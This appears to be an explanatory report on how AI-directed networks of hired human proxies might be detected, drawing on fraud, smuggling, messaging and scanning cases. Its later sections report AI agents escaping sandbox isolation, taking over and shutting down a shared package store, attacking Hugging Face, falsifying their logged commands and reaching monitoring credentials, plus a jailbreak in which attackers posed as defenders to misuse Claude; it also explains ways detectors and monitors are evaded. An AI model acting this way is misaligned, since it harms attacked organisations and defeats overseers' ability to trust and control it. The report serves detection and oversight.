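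Christina Chapman of Arizona was one of these helpers. According to US court documents, a stranger messaged her on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be the American face of a company. From October 2020 to October 2023 she ran what investigators call a laptop farm, keeping employers' computers switched on in her house so that workers overseas could log in and appear to be in the United States. The US Justice Department announced in July 2025 that a court had sentenced her to 102 months in prison. It said the scheme had involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

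Her case left records with almost every kind of organisation in this story:

| Who had a record | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Employers | An address for the laptop, and an identity that belonged to someone else |
| Banks | Wages for several supposed employees going into Chapman's accounts, and transfers abroad |
| Tax authorities | Income in the names of people who had never earned it |
| Carriers | 49 laptops and other devices sent abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border |
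| Chapman herself | More than 90 laptops, with notes matching them to employers and false identities |

An employer had little reason to question one laptop sent to one house. The pattern was visible only to someone who compared employers or searched the house, as the FBI did in October 2023. These records were enough to prove the case, but none of them might have prompted suspicion in the first place.

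Other cases took about as long. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Its American helpers set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts to make the workers seem to belong to real businesses. In November 2025 three American men pleaded guilty to hosting laptops for overseas workers between 2019 and 2022. Two of them also took drug tests on the workers' behalf. Two of the three earned only $3,450 and $4,500 in total, so people can be willing to help for little money despite the risk of prison.

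The same schemes used gig platforms. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who pleaded guilty in November 2025, supplied overseas workers with freelance-site accounts in other people's names. Prosecutors said he managed as many as 871 identities and that some of his customers also worked with Chapman. A platform that checked the identity behind such an account would have found a real person's name but would not have learned who was using the account.

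These cases differ from an AI-directed network in two important ways. The hidden operator was the employee rather than the employer, and the money came from fraud. Victims of identity theft complain, for example when they find that they owe tax on someone else's wages, whereas a lawful payroll would produce no such victims. The helpers more closely resemble the people in an AI-directed network. Like a worker who looks after servers in a storage unit, Chapman had a fixed address, a bank account and a steady supply of parcels, and the network depended on her. Investigators still did not search her house for about three years, even though a hostile government was behind the scheme and hundreds of companies were affected.

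### What workers notice and could report

Workers can notice things that no platform records. The man who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4 asked whether he was talking to a robot before anyone else had reason to ask. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* also reports that when Rogers hesitated over the flower delivery, the agent sent him ten messages in a day, some only half an hour apart. The agent then began writing to his work email. Few human clients would message a stranger that often about a flower delivery, even if they were just as impatient.

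Other warning signs come from the job itself. In *The Rise of Criminal Bounties on Emerging Hiring Platforms*, Steiner describes being approached on RentAHuman about what looked like a normal programming job. The client wanted him to run a set of files on his own computer, which he took for an attempt at cybercrime. Nobody has confirmed his account, but it illustrates how a worker with the right skills can spot a problem that the wording of an advert would not reveal.

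The large platforms already give workers ways to complain. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* points them to a "Report this HIT" link (a HIT is one of the site's small online tasks). Airtasker's *Posters Community Guidelines* mention a similar button on every task, and Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bans unlawful jobs and asks people to report safety incidents. These policies are mainly about broken rules and danger. Someone who plugs in twelve servers for a polite client has seen neither, so they might not think there is anything to report.

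A more useful form would ask about facts rather than suspicions. A worker could say whether they had ever spoken to the client, where the job took place, who else was there, whether the client moved the conversation to another service and whether the payment came from a different name. The platform has no other source for most of this. A single answer would be weak evidence, since many honest clients never speak to the workers they hire. But if workers hired by three different accounts described the same storage unit, the platform would have found a link between the accounts that was missing from its own records.

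Workers also need to be able to report a client without losing their pay. On RentAHuman, the client approves the work before the platform releases the money, so complaining too early could cost the worker the whole fee. One of the preprint's two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend preventing clients from closing a job after people have applied unless they pay or formally reject the work. If the platform also guaranteed the fee while it investigated a complaint, a worker could report doubts on the day of the job, while the client's account was still open.

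## What do shipping, customs and purchase records add?

If workers hired by three different accounts described the same storage unit, a carrier's delivery records could confirm that goods went there. Goods are harder to disguise than messages, which an operator can encrypt and send from anywhere under any name. A server has a weight and a size, has to end up at an address, and usually needs a carrier to deliver it. The buyer can lie about what is in the box, but the lie has to be consistent with records that other people make.

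| Record | Who holds it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order and invoice | Seller and buyer | Items, quantity, price, billing and delivery addresses |
| End-user certificate | Seller of restricted goods | The buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods and where |
| Packing list and transport papers | Seller, carrier, and any freight forwarder (a firm that arranges shipping for others) | Sender, recipient, contents, weight |
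| Customs declaration | Customs office | Importer or exporter, type of goods, weight, declared value |
| Parcel scans | Carrier | Time and place of each handover, often a signature |
| Ship positions | Companies and authorities that pick up ships' radio signals | Ship's identity, position and time |

Any of these records can be false, so investigators look for two that conflict, such as an invoice for a customer in one country and a record of delivery to another.

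### How customs decides what to open

Customs officers can open only a small part of what crosses a border. Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *GraphFC*, cite World Bank reports that put the usual share at 5 per cent or lower. They built a model to choose which declarations to inspect and tested it on real customs data from three countries. It works like this:

1. An importer declares the type of goods, quantity, weight and value.
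2. Decision trees turn these details into combinations that may matter, such as a weight above 100 kilograms with a quantity below five.
3. A graph links the declaration to others with the same importer or the same type of goods, and a graph neural network passes information along the links. A newly registered company has no earlier declarations, but the model can still compare its goods with other importers' shipments.
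4. The model learns first from all declarations, including those that nobody inspected, and then from the ones with inspection results.
5. For each new declaration, it predicts the chance of fraud and the extra money an inspection would bring in. Officers start at the top of the ranking.

Low inspection rates leave a model with few results to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained older models on random samples drawn from about 2 million declarations from one country, all with known outcomes. The models did about equally well with any sample covering more than 30 per cent of the declarations, but much worse with smaller ones. About 72 per cent of the 90 countries in their comparison inspect less than 30 per cent.

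In its best result, the new model's recall was 252 per cent higher than the leading earlier model's, so it caught about three and a half times as much of the fraud. That could mean it caught 70 of every 100 frauds instead of 20, or 7 instead of 2.

The ranking also affects what the model can learn later, because officers get results only from the shipments they open. Suppose the model has learned that importers often undervalue shoes. Officers open shoe shipments and find more undervalued shoes, so the model scores shoes even higher. If someone starts undervaluing servers, nobody opens those shipments, so the model never gets a result that would correct its low scores for servers.

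*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of fraudulent claims rather than customs, proposes choosing cases partly at random, so that investigators usually pick high-scoring cases and occasionally pick low-scoring ones. In a simplified version, a customs office that receives 10,000 declarations a day and can inspect 500 might take 450 from the top of the ranking and 50 at random from the rest. If 1 per cent of the rest involved a new kind of fraud, the random inspections would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding a case in one day and a 92 per cent chance within five days. The office would miss whatever it would have found by inspecting the next 50 declarations in the ranking instead. The random sample would also almost certainly never include a covert network that imports one crate a year.

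Such a network might not rank highly either. Singh and colleagues count only undervaluation as fraud, because it is the most common kind and costs the state money. If an operator declares its servers at full price and pays the duty, there is no undervaluation for the model to detect.

Anomaly detection can look for other irregularities without inspection results. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, applied it to 100,000 trade records and found 1,351 shipments with an unusual price per kilogram. A combined score that also considered vague descriptions flagged 1,288 shipments for customs review. Bin Ramli argues that the method works because it detected a surge in very large trades in early 2021, around the time of a new American law. But importers may have been responding to the law legally, so the surge is weak evidence that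 the method can find smugglers.

### Checking where ships have been

Sea freight adds a record of ships' movements that neither the buyer nor the seller writes. The International Maritime Organization requires passenger ships and all vessels over 300 gross tons to broadcast their identity and position by radio, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026). These broadcasts can stop or be wrong. Ships get their position from GPS, and civilian GPS signals usually carry no proof of who sent them, so someone can make a ship report the wrong position by sending it a false signal, which is called spoofing.

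Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, look for spoofing in two stages. Their program first picks out jumps that no ship could make, such as 100 kilometres in ten minutes. It then keeps only those where several ships appear to jump from the same area to the same false location, because a jump by one ship is often a data error. The program found recurring events in the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and elsewhere. Winkel and colleagues caution that some ordinary errors still pass both stages in busy waters, and that position data alone can't establish who was responsible.

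The second stage makes the method less useful against smuggling because it removes any single ship with a false position. Such a ship might interest customs more than a group of ships whose positions all jump together, probably because of someone else's signal.

Satellite images provide an independent check. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) describes a system that detects ships in radar and optical images and matches them to broadcasts. The program measures the distance from every ship to every broadcast position and chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. For example, an image might show ships at kilometres 0 and 4 of a channel, with broadcasts from kilometres 3 and 9. Pairing the closest two first, 4 with 3, would leave the others 9 kilometres apart, for a total of 10. Pairing 0 with 3 and 4 with 9 gives a total of 8, so the program chooses those pairs. Analysts can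 then look more closely at any ship left without a broadcast.

*Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) applies the same idea to rivers and notes that crews often switch off their transmitters to hide smuggling or illegal fishing. A broadcast can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as a gap in radio reception or a boat too small to need a transmitter.

Tracking ship positions would probably help little in finding an AI-directed proxy network. Positions show where a ship went but not what was in its containers, and an operator with twelve crates on a scheduled cargo ship doesn't control the ship's route or transmitter. Tracking would help more if the network hired its own boat.

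### AI chips and their hidden customers

AI chip smuggling resembles a proxy network more closely, because front companies and paid helpers obtain goods for a hidden customer. The United States requires a licence to export many advanced chips to China. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that the US government had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations by November 2026. Most of what follows comes from prosecutors' allegations, which courts have not yet tested.

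In one case, the seller noticed that something was wrong. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, a man from Atlanta ordered 750 servers from a California company in October 2023, for about $170 million. He claimed to represent a company in Thailand, signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million of the price. Before a compliance review, he asked the seller to add two associates to the email thread. The seller replied that one associate's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chipmaker then could not verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through. Three months after the emails, he tried to buy 500 servers for a second Thai company, but that purchase also failed.

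The order, certificate and deposit had not stopped the sale. The warning signs came from an email list and a failed attempt to verify the customer, neither of which would appear in customs data. Prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, about two years later.

In a Florida case, the buyer's purchases did not match its line of business. Prosecutors say a fake real-estate business in Tampa served as a front for sending hundreds of Nvidia chips through Malaysia to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that the business had never completed a property deal. A program could compare each buyer's line of business with its orders, though it would also flag a genuine property company fitting out a data centre.

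Sometimes the source of a buyer's money doesn't match the user named in the purchase records. In October 2025, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu had told the seller, Lenovo, that the user was an AI company in Thailand, The Wire China reports. But more than $50 million of his funding had come by wire transfer from China. Finding this kind of mismatch usually requires combining the seller's records with the bank's, because the seller doesn't usually know where a customer's money came from and the bank doesn't usually know which user the customer named.

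Prosecutors also allege that others in the scheme described the chips as generic computer parts on the export papers. A customs model that checks price per kilogram might flag such a shipment if the declared value was accurate, because advanced chips cost far more by weight than most computer parts.

In other cases, the papers match until the goods have left the country. Prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The packing list for 27 servers gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, and exports to Malaysia did not need a licence at the time. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, an associate told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Lui's company received more than $176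 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in 2024. Its bank might have questioned such large payments to a seller of servers from firms that move goods for others.

### What the checks missed

The largest alleged scheme got through far more checks. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say it sent many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. EconoTimes identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro, which is not a defendant.

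The documents were consistent with each other, allegedly because insiders helped produce them. One of the accused was a co-founder and senior vice-president of the manufacturer. In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, but prosecutors say these were non-working replicas. Testing the machines, rather than just counting them, might have revealed this. EconoTimes reports that one defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty in November 2026, while the co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

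Automated monitoring may have helped in another inquiry. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, in 2024 after what officials call "proactive monitoring" identified suspicious activity. This could mean anything from a machine-learning model to an official reading trade statistics. It is also unclear whether the suspicion was correct. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that officials announced no charges. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports that, according to Megaspeed, American, Malaysian and Nvidia inspections found no violations.

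Singapore also shows how often honest records disagree. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to sales there, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use in the country, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most of these chips go straight to other countries. Flagging every sale billed to one country and delivered to another would therefore catch a lot of ordinary trade.

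MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement in November 2026 to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is, so sellers already had to know who owned the buyer. The new rule also covers some remote use of chips in foreign data centres, because a customer who rents computing power receives no shipment.

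### Sellers of hazardous goods

Chip sellers have a strong reason to check their customers. In the year to May 2026, the Commerce Department announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China (Fortune, 2026). Many sellers of hazardous biological and chemical goods also screen customers and orders. They may ask who the customer is, whether they belong to a suitable institution, and whether the order fits that institution's work. Some companies that make DNA to order, as the laboratories in Yudkowsky's scenario do, also check whether the requested sequence is dangerous.

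Unlike most of the methods described so far, this kind of screening can stop a purchase without anyone working out whether an AI is behind it. But it depends on sellers enforcing their own rules, and the supplier in OpenAI's chemistry test may not have done so.

Each seller also sees only its own orders, so it can't judge everything a customer has bought. Sellers could use the private matching techniques proposed for banks to compare customer lists, but a laboratory's orders can reveal unpublished research. Honest laboratories also buy from many suppliers, so a match between two lists would mean little unless the sellers knew what the goods were for.

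### Errands with everyday goods

Export officials look for restricted chips going to certain countries, and laboratory suppliers look for dangerous materials. Neither would notice someone buying twelve second-hand servers from a domestic reseller. Because the sale is domestic, it involves no customs declaration or end-user certificate. The carrier delivers heavy boxes to a storage unit, as it might for any small online shop.

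The carrier could still connect three companies with different directors and banks if they all sent equipment to the same unit. But a shared delivery address is as ambiguous as a shared registered address, so the carrier would need another reason to look at this unit.

Many errands leave even fewer records. If a worker buys a phone or a padlock in a shop with his own money, there is no shipment, and the shop records only an ordinary sale. The operator's involvement might appear only in the messages that told the worker what to buy and the payment that reimbursed him.

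## What can messages reveal, and who is able to look?

When an operator tells a worker to buy a padlock and take it to a storage unit, the shop and the bank record parts of the errand, but the message contains the whole instruction. The message's text is its content, and its metadata often includes a device or internet address as well as the sender, recipient and time. Whether someone can read the content or the metadata depends on which systems they can access.

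| Observer | Content | Metadata | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider, the company that runs the model | What the user asked and what the model wrote, including drafts of messages to workers | Account, payment card, times, number of requests | Covers only its own models |
| Job platform or unencrypted message service | Full text | Accounts, times, devices, login addresses | The conversation can move elsewhere |
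| Encrypted message service | None | Varies, but usually at least an account and connection times | Cannot read what it carries |
| Telephone or internet company | Ordinary text messages in transit, but nothing sent through encrypted apps | Numbers, times, rough locations, which services a device contacted | Can't tell whom an app's user is writing to |
| State with a warrant | Whatever these companies hold, plus any phone it seizes | The same | Usually needs a suspect first |
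| Recipient | Every message sent to them | What appears on their screen | Knows about one errand |

### Patterns without the text

Suppose one account sends instructions to the 45 contractors from the three-firm example, and the contractors have never heard of each other. In an ordinary workplace of 45 people, perhaps 200 of the 990 possible pairs would write to each other, or about 20 per cent. In the covert payroll, the figure would be close to zero. A program could calculate this share without reading the messages, but it would also pick out letting agents, recruiters and dentists who send appointment reminders.

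The operator could also use a separate account for each contractor. The graph would then be 45 unconnected pairs, and only a shared device, phone number or login address would link them. The message service might have those details, although Tor hides the login address, and the agent in AISI's test used Tor.

Fast replies are weak evidence that a machine is sending them. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) studied 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers and often forward each other's posts. Half of the forwards came within about two hours of the original post, and a tenth came within about two minutes.

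### How to find accounts with one operator

People who study online propaganda have a similar problem, because dozens of accounts that look independent may belong to one operator. Their usual method, coordination detection, rests on an assumption that *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) spells out: honest users behave in somewhat individual ways, so a group without much individuality is suspicious. It works roughly like this:

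1. The program lists what each account did, such as the links it posted, the phrases it used, the people it contacted and the times it was active.
2. It draws a graph that joins each account to those things.
3. It turns this into a graph of accounts alone, in which two accounts have a stronger link the more they have in common.
4. It allows for what chance would produce.
5. It looks for groups whose members still have unusually strong links to each other.

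For the fourth step, a day has 720 two-minute slots. If two unrelated accounts each post in 20 of them at random, they should share about 0.6 slots on average (20 × 20 ÷ 720). Sharing 12 would be very hard to explain by chance. But people sleep, and if both accounts post only during the same 12 hours, the expected number rises to about 1.1. A goal in a football match that both are following could push it far higher. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that coordinated patterns can emerge without anyone planning them.

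Newer systems combine the graph with the text. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a program for finding fake reviews. FraudSquad adds a numerical summary of each review's text to a graph of reviews, so it can look for accounts that post at the same time and write in a similar way.

These methods are aimed at accounts that one operator runs, such as the fake identities that pressured a software maintainer in AISI's test, or several client accounts recruiting on one gig platform. They are much less suited to finding the workers, who are separate people with their own habits and different errands.

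### What happens when an AI writes the messages

Nobody has a reliable list of which real accounts are coordinated, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis invented coordinated accounts. They collected 1.07 million Telegram messages about the wars in Gaza and Iran and other topics, had a language model write fictional campaigns, and inserted these into their copy of the data. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Every channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed the campaign's story.

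The program counted matching posts for each pair of channels and divided by the square root of the product of their total posts. Without the division, big news outlets scored highest because they cover the same events. With the division, two outlets that each publish 1,000 posts and have 60 matches score 0.06. After a fortnight, two campaign channels with four matching posts a day have 56 matches among 196 posts each and score 0.29. At one matching post a day, they score only 0.09, not far above the outlets.

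The table gives the ROC area, here for ranking campaign channels above real ones. Guessing would score 50.

| Signal | Easy case | ROC area | Harder case | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy and paste | 100 | Each channel rewords the story | 36–53 |
| Shared web link | Posts carry the same link | 100 | Posts have no link | About 50 |
| Posting at the same time | All post within five minutes | 95–97 | Posts spread over six hours | 42–54 |
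| Similar words | Reworded stories with distinctive names | 86–93 | Vague stories without names | 74–80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 100 | One vague post a day | 87–94 |

An operator with a language model can effortlessly make changes that defeat the first three signals. The last signal is much harder to defeat. It uses a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian.

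The ROC area for the quiet campaigns was still high, at 87 to 94, but an analyst who checked the ten highest-ranked channels would have found at most one campaign channel. To catch 80 per cent of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign, the program had to flag about 17 per cent of the real channels. It wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the real channels that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Some of these groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because channels that relay the same sources resemble a campaign.

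A covert employer would probably be even harder to detect from its messages than a propaganda channel, which has to repeat a message, because it could send twelve workers on twelve different errands without repeating itself. Its recruitment messages might be more alike, as the reused job adverts on RentAHuman were.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran the test in a simulation where a language model wrote everything, including the innocent channels. The innocent channels resembled each other about 40 times more than real channels do, and the ROC area for similar meaning fell to between 57 and 61, partly because the campaign channels published more cover posts. They suggest that real platforms could move in the same direction as more people write with AI. The simulation probably exaggerates this, because one model wrote for every channel, whereas real people use different models and ask them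 for different things.

### Can software tell that an AI wrote a message?

A detector of AI-written text learns from examples of human and machine writing and then scores new text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on summaries of 642 academic papers. Neither flagged any original summary from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots were available. Pangram missed less than 3 per cent of the new summaries that a model wrote from the full papers, and GPTZero missed about 15 per cent.

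Those are good results, but they cover only the two extremes. When the model rewrote a human summary to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the results and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. When the researchers put all the AI-written texts through a "humanizer", a program sold for disguising AI text, both detectors missed more than 96 per cent. The detectors were therefore much more likely to flag human writing polished with AI than AI writing that had been deliberately disguised.

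Results on other kinds of text vary a lot:

- *Admissions essays.* *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirmed that both detectors rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT. But counting essays labelled "mixed" and accepting less confident results raised the false-positive rate about tenfold. The study could not measure misses, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI.
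- *Web pages.* *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors to flag 1 per cent of human text, but the rate on real pages was higher. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were setting the detectors off.
- *Kazakh.* *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one freely available detector flagged 81.4 per cent of human-written passages and tended to score human text as more machine-like than machine text.

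The messages that matter here would be harder for a detector than any of these. The academic summaries averaged about 180 words, while a message like "The door code is 4417, boxes arrive at three" has only nine.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only who uses AI to write, which is now common, and not who decides what a worker should do. Suppose a gig platform has 10,000 clients. Three thousand of them write their messages with a chatbot, perhaps because the worker speaks another language, and one other client is an AI acting for no one. The detector would correctly flag all 3,001, without distinguishing the AI client from the rest. A negative result is no more useful, because an AI directing workers could use a humanizer or pay a person to rewrite its messages.

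### The company that runs the model

The AI provider is the observer closest to the operator. If a model plans an errand, chooses a worker and writes the instructions, all of that passes through the provider's computers. Encrypting the message to the worker doesn't hide it from the provider, because the provider's model wrote it before anyone encrypted it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a provider catching a hidden operator this way. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude model to break into computer systems. It believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. They split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate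 on their own, and told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests.

This worked for a while. Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but does not describe the detector or say when the campaign began. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. They concluded from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. At its peak, Claude made several requests a second, far faster than a person could. It also read much more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

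Apart from the account bans, little of this would apply to an AI-directed proxy network. Hiring a director and two workers takes a few dozen messages over several weeks, which would not produce a noticeable burst of requests. The tasks, like those in the storage-unit example, would look legitimate both separately and together. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If an operator used one company's model to plan and another's to write, each provider would see only part of the operation. The account of this case also comes from the company whose product was involved, although it does not flatter that company. Anthropic has continued to publish misuse reports, including one in September 2026.

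### Seventy thousand messages on the provider's own computers

In July 2026 OpenAI failed to notice a large conversation among its own agents. It was testing how well its models could attack software, in sandboxes meant to keep the agents apart. The agents found they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages they all used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

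METR did not examine how OpenAI noticed, so most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report. The account of Hugging Face's part comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | The report names no immediate response |
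| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | A program testing many network connections | Responders traced it to the evaluation and the board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's system monitoring | Artifactory had crashed under heavy use | Responders found that agents had taken it over, shut it down and made fixes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | Linked warning signs in its own security records | It removed the intruder and published the incident on 16 July |
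| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual requests involving Artifactory accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI's responders | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

OpenAI had the text of the messages, yet its three automated alerts came from side effects: a network scan, a crash and odd account activity. The alert that led to the discovery came six days after the period METR studied. People had noticed the earlier board in May and June, but OpenAI says the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Access to the content was of little use without a person or program assigned to read it and authorised to act.

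The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses for the public versions of its models. It says its production systems would have recognised the activity as unsafe, and METR thinks the normal filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. But messages about breaking into servers are easier to recognise as dangerous than messages about hiring a cleaner.

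METR's investigators reconstructed the conversation from a copy OpenAI made of the message board on 20 July and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators estimate that the agents in these transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant board activity. The logs were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

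The logs may not be fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for part of its security monitoring tool. An AI can therefore also reach the systems of an observer this close to it.

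Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system was attacking it, but not whose system it was. It later matched about 17,600 of the agents' actions with its own records, according to the reconstruction quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of those actions were recorded in logs on an outside service that the agents had used.

If the agents had run on private hardware, there would have been no provider to make the connection. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so that no AI company receives the prompts or replies. Hugging Face did this for its own investigation, using a model called GLM-5.2, and none of the data left its systems. The commercial models it tried first had refused to analyse the attack because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A covert operator with suitable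 hardware could have the same privacy, leaving only the platforms, the network companies and the people who receive its messages able to observe its activity.

### Encryption and warrants

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles the message and only the recipient's device has the key to unscramble it. The service that carries the message can't read it. A court can order the service to hand over what it has, but that doesn't include the key and may be little more than an account's phone number and when it last connected.

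Most legal systems protect the content of messages more strongly than metadata. American police generally need a warrant, based on probable cause, to read someone's stored messages, but they can often get records of who contacted whom on weaker grounds. In Britain, a minister and a judicial commissioner must normally both approve a warrant to intercept messages, while metadata requests go through a lighter procedure. Either way, investigators need a reason to look at a particular person, much as banks do before they share records.

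A worker's phone is the easiest way around encryption. It holds readable copies of the operator's messages unless the app has deleted them, and the worker can choose to show them to the police.

### Scanning private messages

Scanning checks everyone's messages rather than only a suspect's. In Europe, the main argument about scanning concerns images of child sexual abuse. A service can compare each picture with a list of known illegal images using a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Detecting new images, or adults grooming children, requires a model that judges the content. On an encrypted service, the user's device would have to run the check before encrypting the message, which is called client-side scanning.

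In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call Chat Control, that would have let authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to scan messages. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that the European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its position in 2023, and that the Danish presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, proposed dropping compulsory scanning in October 2025. A temporary rule that let companies scan voluntarily expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament rejected an extension by one vote. The rule returned in July through what *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* calls a procedural trick.

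As of 1 December 2026, the replacement allows voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Negotiators on the permanent law have provisionally excluded encrypted content. They still disagree about whether companies may look for new images and grooming, and whether scanning should require a specific target and a judge's approval. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. A leaked Irish presidency proposal, summarised in HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*, would make voluntary scanning permanent and add orders aimed at individual users or particular parts of a service.

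Britain already has a broader power in law. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom require a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. While the bill was in Parliament, ministers said Ofcom could do so only where suitable technology existed. The two sides dispute whether it exists for encrypted services.

TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes an open letter against scanning from more than 600 scientists. They argue that people can easily evade the image fingerprints, that false matches could lead to accusations against innocent users, and that nobody can yet detect new images or grooming with error rates below a few per cent. They also say client-side scanning defeats the purpose of encryption, even though it happens before the message is sent. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, Breyer (2026), a prominent opponent of the law,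 welcomed the failure of September's talks to permit mass scanning permanently.

Supporters of scanning point first to the amount of abuse material in circulation. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove it, told TechRadar that there is so much that limiting detection to known suspects would be a mistake. Its chief technology officer has called the technical objections "misconceptions". National governments also worry that services would find fewer images if they could check only individual suspects. That seems likely, since much of the material presumably comes from people nobody had suspected.

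Neither side is arguing about AI operators, and the European rules would not permit a search for them. Scanning would also be poorly suited to finding them, because it works best with a list of known illegal images to compare against, and nobody could write such a list for errands. A scan of every message in Europe would find "collect the boxes at three and text me when you're done" in thousands of innocent conversations.

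## How can something so rare be found without flagging thousands of innocent people?

Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 100 million accounts serve an AI-directed proxy network, and that a detector finds 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent accounts. It would flag 900 of the network's accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only 0.9 per cent of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right, a detector that found the same 900 accounts could wrongly flag no more than nine innocent accounts in every million.

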